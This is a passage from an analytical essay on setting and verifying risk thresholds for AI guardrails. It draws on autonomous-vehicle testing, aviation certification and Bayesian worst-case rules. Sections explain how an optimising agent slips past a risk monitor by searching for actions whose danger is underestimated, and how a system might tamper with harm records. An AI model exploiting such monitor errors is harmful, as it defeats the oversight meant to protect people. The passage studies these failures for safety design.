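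That is the best case, in which the cars cause no deaths. If they do cause deaths but are 20 percent safer than human drivers, showing the difference would take about 5 billion miles. An 80 percent chance of detecting it would take 11 billion miles, which the same fleet would need about 500 years to drive. Kalra and Paddock concluded that before release, developers could not show by test driving alone that their cars were safe enough.

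The amount of testing needed depends heavily on which event counts as harm. Bishop (2016), in a reply headed *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, suggested counting crashes instead of deaths, which would need only about a million miles. He reasoned that seat belts and air bags would still stop many crashes from becoming fatal. This works as long as crashes lead to deaths no more often in driverless cars than in ordinary ones. A system whose rare failures were unusually severe could pass a test based on crashes and still cause more deaths than ordinary cars do.

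By the end of June 2026, Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five American areas, almost the distance RAND calculated. Waymo reports 0.01 crashes involving a serious injury or death per million miles, against 0.21 for human drivers in the same places. That is about three such crashes, where human drivers would have had 58. The difference is far too large to be chance, although the fleet did have some failures.

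Waymo drove those miles while carrying passengers. It had already judged the cars ready on other grounds, using what it calls a safety case, and treats the road data as a check on that judgment. Waymo could not have collected this data if a guardrail had blocked every trip until the data was complete.

### Counting what the assessor already knows

Unlike the RAND formula, conservative Bayesian inference takes into account what engineers know before testing starts, while making pessimistic assumptions about everything they don't know. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) attributes the method to Bishop and colleagues, who developed it for safety-critical software that had run without failing.

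Ordinary Bayesian inference requires a complete prior, with a weight for every possible failure rate. Assessors can rarely justify one, and when failures are rare the result depends heavily on it. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that needs only a partial prior. For example, an assessor might be 90 percent confident, from simulations and checks of the safety subsystems, that a car is 100 times safer than a human driver. Infinitely many priors fit that statement, and the method finds the one that gives the least confidence, after the test drives, that the car meets the required safety level.

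When the drives produce no deaths, the least favourable prior puts 90 percent of the weight on the engineering goal and the other 10 percent just above the failure rate the assessor wants to rule out. That 10 percent has the same role as the rival theory in the hospital example, and it shrinks just as slowly.

To show with 95 percent confidence that the car is at least as safe as a human driver, Zhao and colleagues need 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of RAND's figure. With only 10 percent prior confidence that the car meets its engineering goal, they need 476 million. Prior knowledge can therefore cut the required mileage several times over, but someone has to justify it, and overconfidence would undermine the result. No amount of driving would show that the car is safer than its engineering goal, because the assessor has stated nothing about death rates below that.

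Deaths increase the required mileage much more under this method than under RAND's. In one comparison, after 43 deaths, Zhao and colleagues need 79 billion miles to support a claim that takes about 5 billion by RAND's method.

Updates also require a lot of new evidence, which matters for AI systems that change every few months. Suppose the developer has completed the 69 million miles and releases a new version. If the assessor is 99 percent sure that the new version is no less safe than the old one, it needs about 19 million more miles. If the assessor is only 80 percent sure, it needs about 170 million, more than the original version did. The original needed fewer because the assessor started with strong confidence that it met the engineering goal, while the only prior claim about the new version is how it compares with the old one.

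Zhao and colleagues also warn that no single prior is the worst case for every question. The most pessimistic prior for one measure of safety can be too optimistic for another. The worst-case rule avoids this problem by searching the retained set again for each action. A guardrail that applied one cautious theory to every action to save computing time would risk being too optimistic about some of them.

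Records that lack detail can cause a similar error. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a monitor that can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. If the log shows that a failure occurred but not which kind, even someone trying to use it cautiously may reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

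Staged release partly avoids the need for huge numbers of trials. Salako and Muhammad describe confidence bootstrapping, a scheme by Bishop and others in which assessors bound the risk over a limited period ahead and extend the operation as safe experience accumulates. By the simple formula, a million harmless trials would justify about 3,300 further actions on a risk budget of 1 percent. That is a small number for a million trials, but staged release lets a system start work long before anyone can certify its whole lifetime.

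### How aviation reaches one in a billion

Aviation has a far stricter target than any of these tests could verify. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, advises in *System Design and Analysis* (2024) that a failure preventing safe flight and landing should have an average probability of about one in a billion or less per flight hour.

The one-in-a-billion figure comes from dividing a risk budget. In the 1960s, British regulators certifying Concorde put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and attributed roughly a tenth of them to aircraft systems. That left one per 10 million hours for all system failures together. The regulators assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 kinds of catastrophic system failure and gave each an equal share of one per billion hours.

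Testing a whole aircraft to that standard would take 3 billion hours without a catastrophic failure, or about 340,000 years for a single plane. Manufacturers rely on redundancy instead. Suppose either of two independent components can keep the plane flying, and each fails once in 100,000 hours. The chance that both fail in the same hour is one in 10 billion, but confirming each component's failure rate takes about 300,000 hours of testing.

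The benefit of using two components disappears if both depend on the same power supply. The FAA therefore asks manufacturers to look for common causes of failure, and normally rejects designs in which a single failure could lead to catastrophe, however improbable that failure seems. Meeting the probability limit is not enough for approval if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

For new systems without adequate data, the FAA allows manufacturers to start with extra caution and relax it later. A component might need frequent checks at first, and fewer once its service record justifies the change. The loss of usefulness is temporary because the aircraft flies in the meantime, and its flights provide the missing data.

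To use this method, AI developers would need to show that their safeguards are similarly independent. Two guardrails trained on the same data may miss the same danger, and multiplying their failure rates would then make the system look much safer than it is.

### What thresholds have people proposed for AI?

Most thresholds for advanced AI are based on what a model can do rather than how likely harm is. Koessler and colleagues, in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), call these capability thresholds. They consider thresholds that directly limit risk more principled but harder to use.

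Developers have largely chosen the easier kind. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) describes one developer's three-level framework. The developer releases a model that gives no significant help towards a catastrophe, withholds one that does, and stops development if a model could uniquely enable a complete catastrophic scenario. Another developer sets numerical limits for biological and chemical risks. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), a survey by an industry body, also finds that thresholds differ between frameworks.

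Laws in California and New York set a minimum size for a catastrophe. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites a common definition of catastrophe as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. A guardrail could use a definition like this as its yes-or-no harm event, but the definition doesn't set the probability at which the guardrail should block an action.

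Anterola and colleagues propose common minimum thresholds based on expected harm. For each way of misusing a model, they multiply the number of attempts per year by the chance of success and the damage per success, then subtract the harm that would occur without AI. If a model led to 1,000 extra attacks a year, each with a 2 percent chance of causing $5 million in damage, the added expected harm would be $100 million. They adjust the result for how the developer releases the model, since people can copy and modify a model whose weights are public.

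The data is the weak point. For cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate of $500 billion in annual damage worldwide (range $100 billion to $1 trillion) and present their other inputs as illustrative. For biological weapons, they find the evidence too limited to support any number. For AI that automates AI research, they drop expected harm and propose a threshold based on how far a model departs from the usual pace of progress.

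In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) recommend Bayesian networks, which break a risk into linked probabilities, for setting cyber thresholds under uncertainty. Participants at a meeting described in the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* doubted that the precise probabilities used in aviation and nuclear power would carry over easily to AI. Experts consulted for the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) wanted thresholds to account for uncertainty, and warned that companies might underestimate risks, deliberately or not, and so stay below the thresholds. Lowering the permitted harm gives companies more reason to underestimate, because more products depend on the estimate.

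These proposals apply to whole models or to a year's harm, so a designer would have to convert them into a threshold for each action. Suppose a society accepted a 1 in 1,000 chance per year that a widely used AI system would cause a catastrophe as the two states define it, and the system took a billion actions a year. Dividing that risk equally among the actions would set C at one in a trillion. Showing from trials alone, with 95 percent confidence, that the system met this threshold would take 3 trillion harmless actions, or 3,000 years of operation. Nearly all the confidence would therefore have to come from prior knowledge of the system and from safeguards that fail independently.

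## How does the cost grow as the system considers more theories?

The safety guarantee holds only if the true theory is in the hypothesis space, so a designer has good reason to include as many theories as possible. But every added theory takes prior weight from the others. When the true theory has less prior weight, the guarantee requires a smaller plausibility cutoff α, which keeps more theories that wrongly predict harm. Data can remove many of these theories, but not those that predict harm only from actions nobody has tried.

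### When the truth is missing

Suppose a forager considers only two theories, that a mushroom is edible and that it is a death cap. The mushroom actually belongs to another poisonous species that shares the features of the edible one. The evidence moves nearly all the weight to the edible theory, so the worst-case rule drops the death-cap theory and the harm estimate falls to zero. A smaller α might have kept the death-cap theory and stopped the forager from eating the mushroom, but only by luck, since that theory is also wrong about this mushroom.

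*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, an online critique of the work by Bengio and colleagues, points out that the bound doesn't give even approximate protection in such a case. It also argues that checking the condition would mean verifying that the system's world model is adequate wherever harm could occur, which is much of the problem the bound was supposed to solve.

Bengio and colleagues note that, with independent observations, the weight moves to the theories whose predictions are closest to the truth, even if the system doesn't consider the true theory. But closeness depends on all the data, and rare harms make up very little of it. Suppose one theory puts a 1 in 10,000 risk of data loss at 1 in a million and is otherwise correct. A second theory has the correct risk of data loss but gives a routine event a 52 percent chance when the true figure is 50 percent. The second theory loses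 weight about twice as fast, even though it is right about data loss.

The safest choice is therefore a very wide space of theories. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter suggest including every theory that a computer program can express, which they consider wide enough to make the assumption harmless. Bengio and colleagues hope to avoid needing one theory that describes everything correctly. They suggest looking for bounds that use only partial explanations, but leave this as an open problem.

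### How a wide space lowers the cutoff

α must be smaller than δ times the true theory's prior weight. If a designer gives 100 theories equal weight and sets δ at 1 percent, α must be below 1 in 10,000. With 10,000 equally weighted theories and the same δ, it must be below 1 in 1,000,000.

Equal weights are impossible when the number of theories is infinite. A common alternative is the Solomonoff prior, which gives simpler theories more weight. If the shortest program for a theory is n bits long, its weight is about 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra bit halves the weight. If the true theory's shortest program is 30 bits long, its prior weight is about one in a billion. With δ at 1 percent, α must then be below 9.3 × 10⁻¹², or roughly one in 100 billion.

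Thirty bits is less than four letters of ordinary computer text. A theory that took 1,000 letters to write down would need 8,000 bits, and its prior weight would have about 2,400 zeros after the decimal point. A realistic theory of a hospital's computer systems would probably be longer.

The length also depends on the programming language, since a program that is short in one language may be long in another. A standard reply is that the choice matters less as data accumulate, because Solomonoff priors based on different languages converge. But nobody can compute these priors exactly, and Neth (2022) argues in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that the reply fails for computable approximations because they do not always converge.

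### How many theories can the rule keep?

Every theory the worst-case rule keeps, other than the top-ranked one, has at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and the theories ranked above it. Adding its weight to theirs therefore multiplies the total by at least 1/(1 − α).

The combined weight starts at the weight of the top theory, w₁, and cannot exceed 1. This inequality, from the proof by Bengio and colleagues that the retained set is finite, also limits the number of retained theories, N:

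N ≤ 1 + ln(1/w₁) / ln(1/(1 − α))

If α is 0.1 and the top theory has half the weight (w₁ = 0.5), the rule can keep at most seven theories. For a very small α, the limit is close to ln(1/w₁)/α. In the 30-bit example, where the top theory also has half the weight, the limit is about 74 billion theories.

The actual maximum is a little lower. The rule keeps theories in order of weight, so no retained theory can be lighter than the last one kept. If the top theory has half the weight, the other half can be divided into at most 54 billion shares large enough to pass. The retained set could be that large if 54 billion theories were equally plausible. The table gives this maximum for true theories of different lengths, with δ at 1 percent and the top theory at 50 percent of the weight.

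| Length of the true theory | Its prior weight | α must be below | Largest possible retained set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 51,000 |
| 20 bits | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 million | 52 million |
| 30 bits | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 billion | 54 billion |
| 40 bits | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 100 trillion | 55 trillion |

Each extra bit in the true theory doubles the maximum, and so does halving δ. If the top theory has 99 percent of the weight instead of 50 percent, the maximum in the 30-bit case falls to about 1 billion.

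### How false alarms add up

Retaining more theories reduces usefulness only if they disagree about which actions are safe. Suppose each of N retained theories has a 0.1 percent chance of wrongly putting a harmless action above the harm threshold. If their errors are independent, the rule blocks the action with probability 1 − 0.999ᴺ. This probability is about 1 percent for ten theories, 10 percent for 100 and 63 percent for 1,000, and it exceeds 99 percent for 5,000.

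With 54 billion theories, each would have to be wrong less than once in 500 billion harmless actions to keep false blocks below 10 percent.

Independence is only one possibility. The result for 1,000 theories depends heavily on whether they are wrong about the same actions.

| Errors of the 1,000 theories | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|
| All wrong about the same actions | 0.1% |
| 20 independent groups of 50, with identical errors within each group | 2% |
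| Independent | 63% |
| Each wrong about different actions | 100% |

Theories that differ only in small details tend to be wrong in the same cases. A thousand versions of the theory that a server's disk is failing, each with a slightly different failure rate, would block about as many updates as one version. A designer can therefore add many such variants without making the system much less useful.

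But a large set of theories also contains some that are mostly right about the world but include one mistaken exception. One might predict that all updates are safe except those installed on a Sunday, and another that all are safe except those larger than a gigabyte. These errors hardly overlap, so each new exception blocks more actions. The loss of usefulness therefore depends more on the number of different exceptions than on the number of theories.

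### What data can remove

These figures describe a system with little evidence, and more evidence can shrink the retained set quickly. If each yes-or-no observation refuted half the remaining false theories, 36 observations would be enough to eliminate 54 billion of them. Doubling the number of theories would require only one more observation.

Real evidence is usually weaker, but the amount needed still grows slowly. In the earlier coin example, one rival theory gave heads a 90 percent chance, and the true theory outweighed it by 20 to 1 after about six tosses. Pushing that rival below a cutoff of one in 100 billion would take about 50 tosses. For a rival that gives heads a 51 percent chance, the number rises from about 15,000 to 127,000. In both cases, a cutoff billions of times smaller requires only about eight times as much data.

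Cohen and Hutter prove a general result of this kind. As data accumulate, the predictions of the agent's observations made by the most plausible theories that together hold a fixed share of the weight all converge to the true theory's. They also suggest that the true theory's tiny prior weight is "less of a bother than it appears". If a mentor (a trusted person or policy) controls the system for a while first, the posterior weights from that period can serve as the new prior weights.

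If the true theory's weight rose from one in a billion to 50 percent during this period, a designer who wanted δ at 1 percent could set α just below 0.005. The rule would then keep at most about 100 theories, instead of 54 billion. However, the designer cannot tell which theory is true, so they would have to justify assuming that it had gained so much weight.

But evidence removes a false theory only if it disagrees with the true one about something the system observes.

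### Theories that fit everything observed so far

Cohen and Hutter show how to construct a theory that no existing data can refute. They copy the true theory and add an exception that makes all rewards zero from the moment a particular event happens. Until then, the copy makes the same predictions as the true theory. If the exception takes ten bits to describe, the copy starts with about a thousandth of the true theory's weight, and it still has about a thousandth after a million observations without the event.

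A guardrail has the same problem with theories in which an untried action causes harm. Even if the true theory had nearly all the weight, a cutoff of 9.3 × 10⁻¹² would keep copies of it that each add an exception of up to about 36 bits. There are billions of possible exceptions that short, and each could block a different action.

Cohen and Hutter use these copies to prove that their agent is safe. If the agent is pessimistic enough, the copy probably stays among the theories it considers, so the agent avoids causing the event. The proof doesn't require anyone to specify which events are bad, so it applies equally to curing a disease that nobody has cured before. In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) acknowledge this drawback in a related design. Their agent does not distinguish good new events from bad ones, so it cannot take some harmless actions, including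 any that require it to perform better than its mentors can.

The result is lock-in, where a block prevents the system from collecting the evidence that would end the block. The forager who had never eaten anything from the north side of the hill is in this position. Suppose one theory is that mushrooms there are as safe as those on the south side. A rival theory has 1/200 of the weight of the first, and under it, eating a north-side mushroom causes poisoning 90 percent of the time. With α at 0.1 percent, the worst-case rule keeps the rival and blocks every meal from the north side. After 10,000 safe meals from the south side, the rival still has 1/200 of the weight. A single safe meal from the north side would cut that to 1/2,000, and the rule would drop the rival.

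Lock-in ends if the evidence comes from somewhere else. Another forager might eat from the north side, or a laboratory might test a sample. For an AI system, a mentor could try the blocked action. Without such help, the loss continues for as long as the system operates, so even a small rate of lock-in can cause a large total loss.

Some theories that the data cannot refute are worth keeping. Bengio and colleagues compare a theory that predicts when harm occurs with one that predicts when someone records it. As long as the records are accurate, the two theories make the same predictions, so their relative weights don't change. If the system could tamper with the records, the theories would differ on whether tampering was harmful. A guardrail that keeps both theories can block the first attempt at tampering, but one that had discarded every untestable alternative might allow it.

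### Average rules can lock in too

Lock-in can happen without a worst-case rule. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) study AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable environment and chooses actions with the highest expected reward. AIXI averages over its theories by weight instead of following the most pessimistic one, but they prove that a bad prior can still keep it repeating almost any fixed habit.

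They call this a dogmatic prior. It gives most of the weight to a theory in which any departure from the habit leads to "hell", meaning zero reward forever. As long as the agent keeps to the habit, the hell theory makes the same predictions as the agent's other theories combined, so its weight never falls.

If rewards range from 0 to 1 and the hell theory has 99 percent of the weight, departing from the habit has an expected reward of at most about 0.01, even if it would earn the maximum reward under every other theory. The agent will not explore unless the expected reward from its habit falls to about that level. In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, the agent earns a reward for each bit it predicts correctly, and its habit is right only a third of the time. The agent never tries random guessing, which would be right half the time.

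The hell theory needs an enormous weight to control AIXI. A theory needs much less weight to trigger a guardrail with a harm threshold C of 1 percent. Under the average rule, a theory that predicts an action is certain to cause harm can block it with slightly more than 1 percent of the weight. Under the worst-case rule with α at one in 100 billion, a billionth of that weight is enough. So a prior that causes no trouble for an average rule may still make a worst-case rule block many actions.

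Leike and Hutter built their dogmatic priors to make the agent fail, and consider them unnatural. They also note that in environments where an agent can recover from any mistake, a Bayesian agent that looks far enough ahead eventually acts optimally. This exception is of little help for a guardrail meant to prevent irreversible harm. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the warning to any Bayesian agent whose environment may include mistakes it cannot undo, if the designer can choose the prior weights freely.

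Extra exploration can free such an agent. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a theory at random, with probability in proportion to its weight, and acts for a time as if it were true. But exploration may cause the harm the guardrail is meant to prevent. Leike and Hutter describe one exploring agent that must take actions it expects to be extremely damaging or dangerous. According to Ebtekar and Cohen, any agent that explores enough to guarantee it eventually acts optimally in every environment must try every possible sequence of actions, including those that destroy it.

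### How slowly confidence can grow

When the system considers a very wide space of theories, learning can be fast for some questions and extremely slow for others. Hutter (2005), in *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence*, describes the central result about the Solomonoff prior, which is that the system's predictions of the next observation converge rapidly to the correct ones if a computable process generates the data. But Ebtekar and Cohen warn that confidence in a claim about the whole future, such as "no reward will ever be negative", can grow more slowly than any computable function.

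The delay comes from theories that predict a late change. One such theory is that a machine works safely for a trillion steps and then fails. "A trillion" is short to write down, so the theory has substantial prior weight, and no evidence from the first trillion steps counts against it. Short programs can also define much larger numbers. The largest number that a program of a given length can output grows faster than any computable function of that length.

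Confidence about the near future grows much sooner. Ebtekar and Cohen consider an event that never happens under the true theory, and add up the probabilities that the system gives, at every step of its life, to the event happening next. On average, the total is at most ln(1/w), where w is the true theory's prior weight. For a true theory of 30 bits, that is about 21. If the harm threshold C is 1 percent, the average rule's estimate could therefore exceed it at most about 2,100 times on average, or about 4,200 times for a theory of 60 bits.

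Under the average rule, doubling the length of the true theory only doubles this limit on false alarms, whereas under the worst-case rule each extra bit doubles the largest possible retained set. But the limit of 2,100 covers only actions that someone takes, so false alarms about a blocked action can continue indefinitely if nobody else takes it.

How much usefulness is lost therefore depends on how the designer defines harm. A guardrail that estimates the risk of harm within an hour of an action can learn from each hour that passes safely, but one that counts harm at any future time may keep blocking the action because of theories that nobody can test for centuries.

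### Belief inertia

Philosophers have studied a similar problem in imprecise probability, which represents a person's beliefs by a set of probability assignments instead of a single one. Someone who knows nothing about a coin might accept every possible prior about its bias, so their probability for heads ranges from 0 to 100 percent. That range may never narrow, however often they toss the coin, a problem known as belief inertia.

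Suppose the coin lands heads 500 times in 1,000 tosses. One prior in the set is weighted as if it already included a million tosses, 900,000 of them heads, so it still gives heads about a 90 percent chance after the new tosses. Another has the same weight in the opposite direction and still gives heads about a 10 percent chance. The set also contains priors that are more extreme and change even less, so the range remains 0 to 100 percent, and a person who always acted on the worst probability in the set would learn nothing from the coin.

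Excluding the stubborn priors solves the problem. If no prior carries more weight than two imaginary tosses, the range after 1,000 real tosses is 49.9 to 50.1 percent. The worst-case guardrail avoids this form of inertia differently. It starts with a single prior over its theories and drops the theories that predict the data badly, so coin tosses would narrow its estimates too.

For an action nobody has tried, the guardrail has the same difficulty as the person with the coin. Its highest harm estimate for that action may stay the same however much evidence it collects about other things. A designer could remove every theory that predicts harm from untried actions, just as the person can exclude stubborn priors. But some untried actions are dangerous, and for those the designer would have removed the true theory, so the guarantee would no longer hold.

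## How much extra caution does inexact inference require?

The calculations so far assume that the system has the exact posterior weight of every theory, as it does in the bandit game. A real system has to approximate these weights because it can't calculate them exactly for billions of theories. The difference between the approximate and exact posteriors is the inference error. Bengio and colleagues leave open how to correct for this error, and they warn that approximating the retained set is much harder than approximating the posterior.

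A designer can allow for inference error by making the guardrail more cautious. One argument against pessimistic guardrails is that this extra caution would block nearly everything. That depends on how large the error is and what kind of limit the designer can prove for it.

### How approximate inference misses theories

Sampling methods approximate the full posterior by drawing theories at random, in proportion to their posterior weight. A theory with a weight of 1 in 100,000 has a 95 percent chance of appearing at least once in about 300,000 independent draws. If the cutoff is 9.3 × 10⁻¹², as it was for a true theory of 30 bits, a theory at the cutoff needs about 320 billion draws for the same chance.

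Independent draws are rarely available. The usual substitute, Markov chain Monte Carlo, starts from one theory and makes a long series of small changes, favouring those that lead to more plausible theories. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) says the classical versions are exact in the limit but often need a lot of computation. They can also get stuck. If the only route between two plausible theories passes through one that is a million times less plausible, the chain takes that step about once in a million attempts.

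Variational methods approximate the exact posterior with the closest member of a family of simple distributions, usually measuring closeness by a Kullback–Leibler divergence that barely penalises omissions. Leaving out theories that hold half the weight adds 0.69 nats to the divergence, and omitting one with a weight of 1 in 100,000 adds 0.00001 nats. A slightly better fit elsewhere outweighs that smaller penalty, even if the omitted theory is the only one that predicts a disaster.

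A neural network can be trained to produce a posterior directly from data, so most of the computation happens before anyone uses it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) favours this approach but describes a weakness. Training can only assess the theories it visits, so the network may never learn about a plausible theory that training misses. The paper suggests supplying all existing scientific theories as candidates, which would prevent some omissions but not the omission of theories nobody has thought of.

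### If the designer can limit the total error

The margins below are original calculations from the definitions of the two rules, not published results.

The total variation distance between two posteriors is the largest difference between the weights they give to any group of theories. Suppose a designer can prove that the computed posterior is within ε of the exact one. At worst, it gives ε too little weight to theories that predict certain harm and ε too much to theories that predict none. The average harm probability is then too low by ε, so the average rule must use a threshold of C − ε. If C is 1 percent and ε is 0.4 percent, the working threshold is 0.6 percent. Once ε reaches C, the working threshold is zero, and the rule blocks every action with any estimated risk.

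In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio and colleagues use a margin of the same form to decide whether a probability is below a limit. They leave measuring the error to future work. Their guardrail also compares log-odds of harm, which makes small errors matter more. If the system estimates a risk of one in a million and may be wrong by 0.1 percentage points, the exact figure could be a thousand times higher.

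The worst-case rule tolerates far less error. Its guarantee requires it to keep every theory whose exact weight is at least α. A theory's computed weight may be up to ε lower than its exact weight, so the rule must keep every theory with a computed weight of at least α − ε. Once ε reaches α, that threshold is zero or below, and the rule can no longer exclude any theory.

For a true theory of ten bits and a failure probability δ of 1 percent, α is about 1 in 100,000. A total variation distance of 0.001 percent can then bring every theory back into the set. An average rule with C at 1 percent would block everything only at a distance almost a thousand times as large.

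### If the designer can limit the error for each theory

Suppose instead that the designer can prove that the logarithm of every theory's computed weight is within η of the logarithm of its exact weight. Each computed weight is then off by at most a factor of e^η. A theory with exact weight α has a computed weight of at least α·e^−η, so the worst-case rule keeps its guarantee if it uses α·e^−η as its cutoff.

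An error of 5 nats is a factor of about 148. The largest possible retained set grows roughly in proportion to 1/α, so lowering the cutoff by that factor lets the set hold about 150 times as many theories. Making the true theory seven bits longer would have roughly the same effect.

More data can make up for this kind of error. A false theory's exact weight may have to fall by a further factor of e^2η before the rule is certain to drop it, because the system could be overstating that weight. With η at 5, that is 10 nats of extra evidence. If the data are tosses of a fair coin, gathering that much evidence takes about 20 tosses when the false theory gives heads a 90 percent chance, and about 50,000 when it gives heads a 51 percent chance.

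### One software update under both limits

Suppose the hospital has tested its update extensively. The computed posterior gives nearly all the weight to the routine theory, under which the risk of losing records is 0.1 percent. The corruption theory, under which the risk is 60 percent, has a computed weight of 1 in 1,000,000. The harm threshold C is 1 percent and the plausibility cutoff α is 1 in 100,000. Without inference error, both rules permit the update.

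| Proven limit on the error | Average rule | Worst-case rule |
|---|---|---|
| No error | 0.1% against a threshold of 1%: permits | drops the corruption theory: permits |
| Total variation of 0.1% | 0.1% against a threshold of 0.9%: permits | keeps every theory: blocks |
| Total variation of 1% | 0.1% against a threshold of zero: blocks | keeps every theory: blocks |
| Log weights within 2 nats | exact average at most 0.1%: permits | cutoff of 1 in 740,000, drops the corruption theory: permits |
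| Log weights within 5 nats | exact average at most 0.11%: permits | cutoff of 1 in 15 million, keeps the corruption theory: blocks |

An error of 5 nats hardly affects the average rule here. The corruption theory's weight could be 148 times the computed value, but 148 in a million is still small.

The worst-case rule blocks the update both when the total variation limit is 0.1 percent and when the log weights may be off by 5 nats, but only the second block is easy to lift. Suppose the hospital runs a disk check that healthy disks always pass and failing disks pass one time in 20. If the disk passes, the corruption theory's weight drops to 1 in 20 million, which is below the cutoff of 1 in 15 million, so the rule permits the update. The check makes no difference under the total variation limit, because even a computed weight of zero doesn't prove that the exact weight is below α.

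### Why a searching agent finds the mistakes

The average error on ordinary actions can be a poor guide to the margin a guardrail needs. Suppose an agent could earn a high reward from an action with a true risk of 20 percent, and the guardrail blocks any action whose estimated risk is above 1 percent. The logarithms of the guardrail's estimates are correct on average, with a standard deviation of 1 nat, so about two thirds of the estimates are within a factor of 2.7 of the true risk. The action passes only if the estimate is at least 20 times too low, which happens about once in 730 attempts.

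The guardrail will almost certainly block the action if the agent proposes it once. But an agent that tries 5,000 variations has a 99.9 percent chance of finding one that passes, assuming the guardrail's errors on them are independent. The guardrail's average error is the same in both cases, but the agent takes only permitted actions, and the guardrail has badly underestimated the risk of every variation it permits.

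The agent can get past the guardrail without intending to deceive it, just by looking for permitted actions with high rewards. When reward and danger rise together, as in the bandit game, the permitted actions with the highest rewards will often be those whose danger the guardrail has missed. *Superintelligent Agents* describes a similar effect in planning, where a search for good policies finds "false treasures" that exist only because the world model is wrong.

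The designer in this example would have to lower the threshold from 1 percent to 0.2 percent to keep the chance of a mistake at 1 percent over 5,000 attempts. For a million attempts, the threshold would have to be 0.07 percent. These margins are tolerable, but they depend on the bell curve that the example assumes. Neural networks can make much larger errors on inputs that someone has optimised to fool them, and Bengio and colleagues ask how to ensure that an agent has not learned to find such loopholes in the risk estimator.

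A proven limit on the total variation distance would still hold under the search, because it applies to all actions at once. If the approximate posterior is within ε of the exact one, the average harm estimate is within ε of its exact value for every action the agent could find. The accuracy argument in *Safety from Honesty* is weaker, because Bengio and colleagues assume that large errors become rare among the questions that arise in use. They acknowledge that some overconfident answers may remain after any finite amount of training, and an agent that searches for those answers makes them more common among the questions that arise.

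### How large are the errors in practice?

Researchers can measure inference error on problems for which they have an exact or very accurate answer. In *Can Transformers Learn Full Bayesian Inference In Context?*, Reuter, Rudner and colleagues (2025) trained transformers, the type of network used in language models, to produce posteriors for three families of statistical models. They drew 1,000 samples from each method and used a classifier to try to distinguish them from samples drawn from the exact solution or from a slow, accurate sampler. A score of 0.5 means the classifier did no better than chance, and 1 means it separated the two sets perfectly.

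A classifier can reach a score of *a* only if the total variation distance is at least 1 − √(2(1 − *a*)). The table shows this minimum, calculated from the average scores on 50 synthetic datasets.

| Statistical model | Transformer: score | Transformer: minimum distance | Best variational method: score | Best variational method: minimum distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalised linear models | 0.657 | 17% | 0.711 | 24% |
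| Factor analysis | 0.568 | 7% | 0.987 | 84% |
| Gaussian mixtures | 0.825 | 41% | 0.985 | 83% |

The smallest of these distances, 7 percent, is seven times a harm threshold of 1 percent and 7,000 times a cutoff of 1 in 100,000. On 17 real datasets, the transformer's minimum distances were 16, 29 and 51 percent. In one mixture problem whose posterior had two peaks, the variational methods did not capture both peaks properly, while the transformer closely matched the accurate sampler.

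Total variation is a strict measure, since two posteriors can be 17 percent apart and still give nearly the same probability of harm for a particular action. But Reuter and colleagues deliberately chose fairly simple posteriors, which are easy problems compared with modelling a hospital or the world. Their method also became less accurate as the data differed more from its training data.

Other results are more encouraging about the bulk of the posterior. In tests with known answers, *Amortized Factor Inference Networks for Posterior Inference* (2026) reports that a network's 90 percent intervals contained 92 percent of the true values. Reweighting the network's samples cut its average error in the posterior mean from 0.047 to 0.012. But a test of 90 percent intervals provides almost no information about theories with a weight of 1 in 100,000, which are the ones the worst-case rule depends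 on.

Approximation is also getting faster. In *Conditional Mean Flows*, Arruda, Hasenauer and Radev (2026) matched the error of a 200-step method with a single step, which made the sampling that relied on it about 200 times faster. Speed matters for a guardrail that must check every action, but matching the error doesn't reduce the extra caution needed. Methods that use little compute often differ substantially from the most accurate reference samplers, according to *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026).

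*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studied ways to estimate how often a small language model produces a particular output, for probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Methods that searched for inputs leading to the output often found none and returned an estimate of zero. A method that recombined the model's internal activations avoided zeros but tended to overestimate the probability. The experiments did not test the probabilities that a language model states for events in the world, which a guardrail built on such a model would use.

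Estimating a one-in-a-million probability as zero is an error of only 0.0001 percentage points, but the error in its logarithm is infinite. The same happens with a theory that a sampler never draws. Its estimated probability is zero, so no finite η covers the error, however small the total variation distance is.

Better search can reduce such omissions. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that repeatedly shifts sampling effort towards partial outputs that look more likely to lead to a rare event. Its estimates were more efficient and reliable than those from plain sampling. A guardrail might search in a similar way for neglected theories that predict harm, although finding more of them would not prove that none remain.

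### When does the extra caution block nearly everything?

The argument that a worst-case rule would block nearly everything is largely right if the rule's designer can limit only the total variation distance. The measured distances are thousands of times larger than a typical α, so the rule would have to count every theory in the hypothesis space. In a wide space, some theory predicts harm from almost any action. Even the 1,024 theories of the bandit game were enough to block most of the arms.

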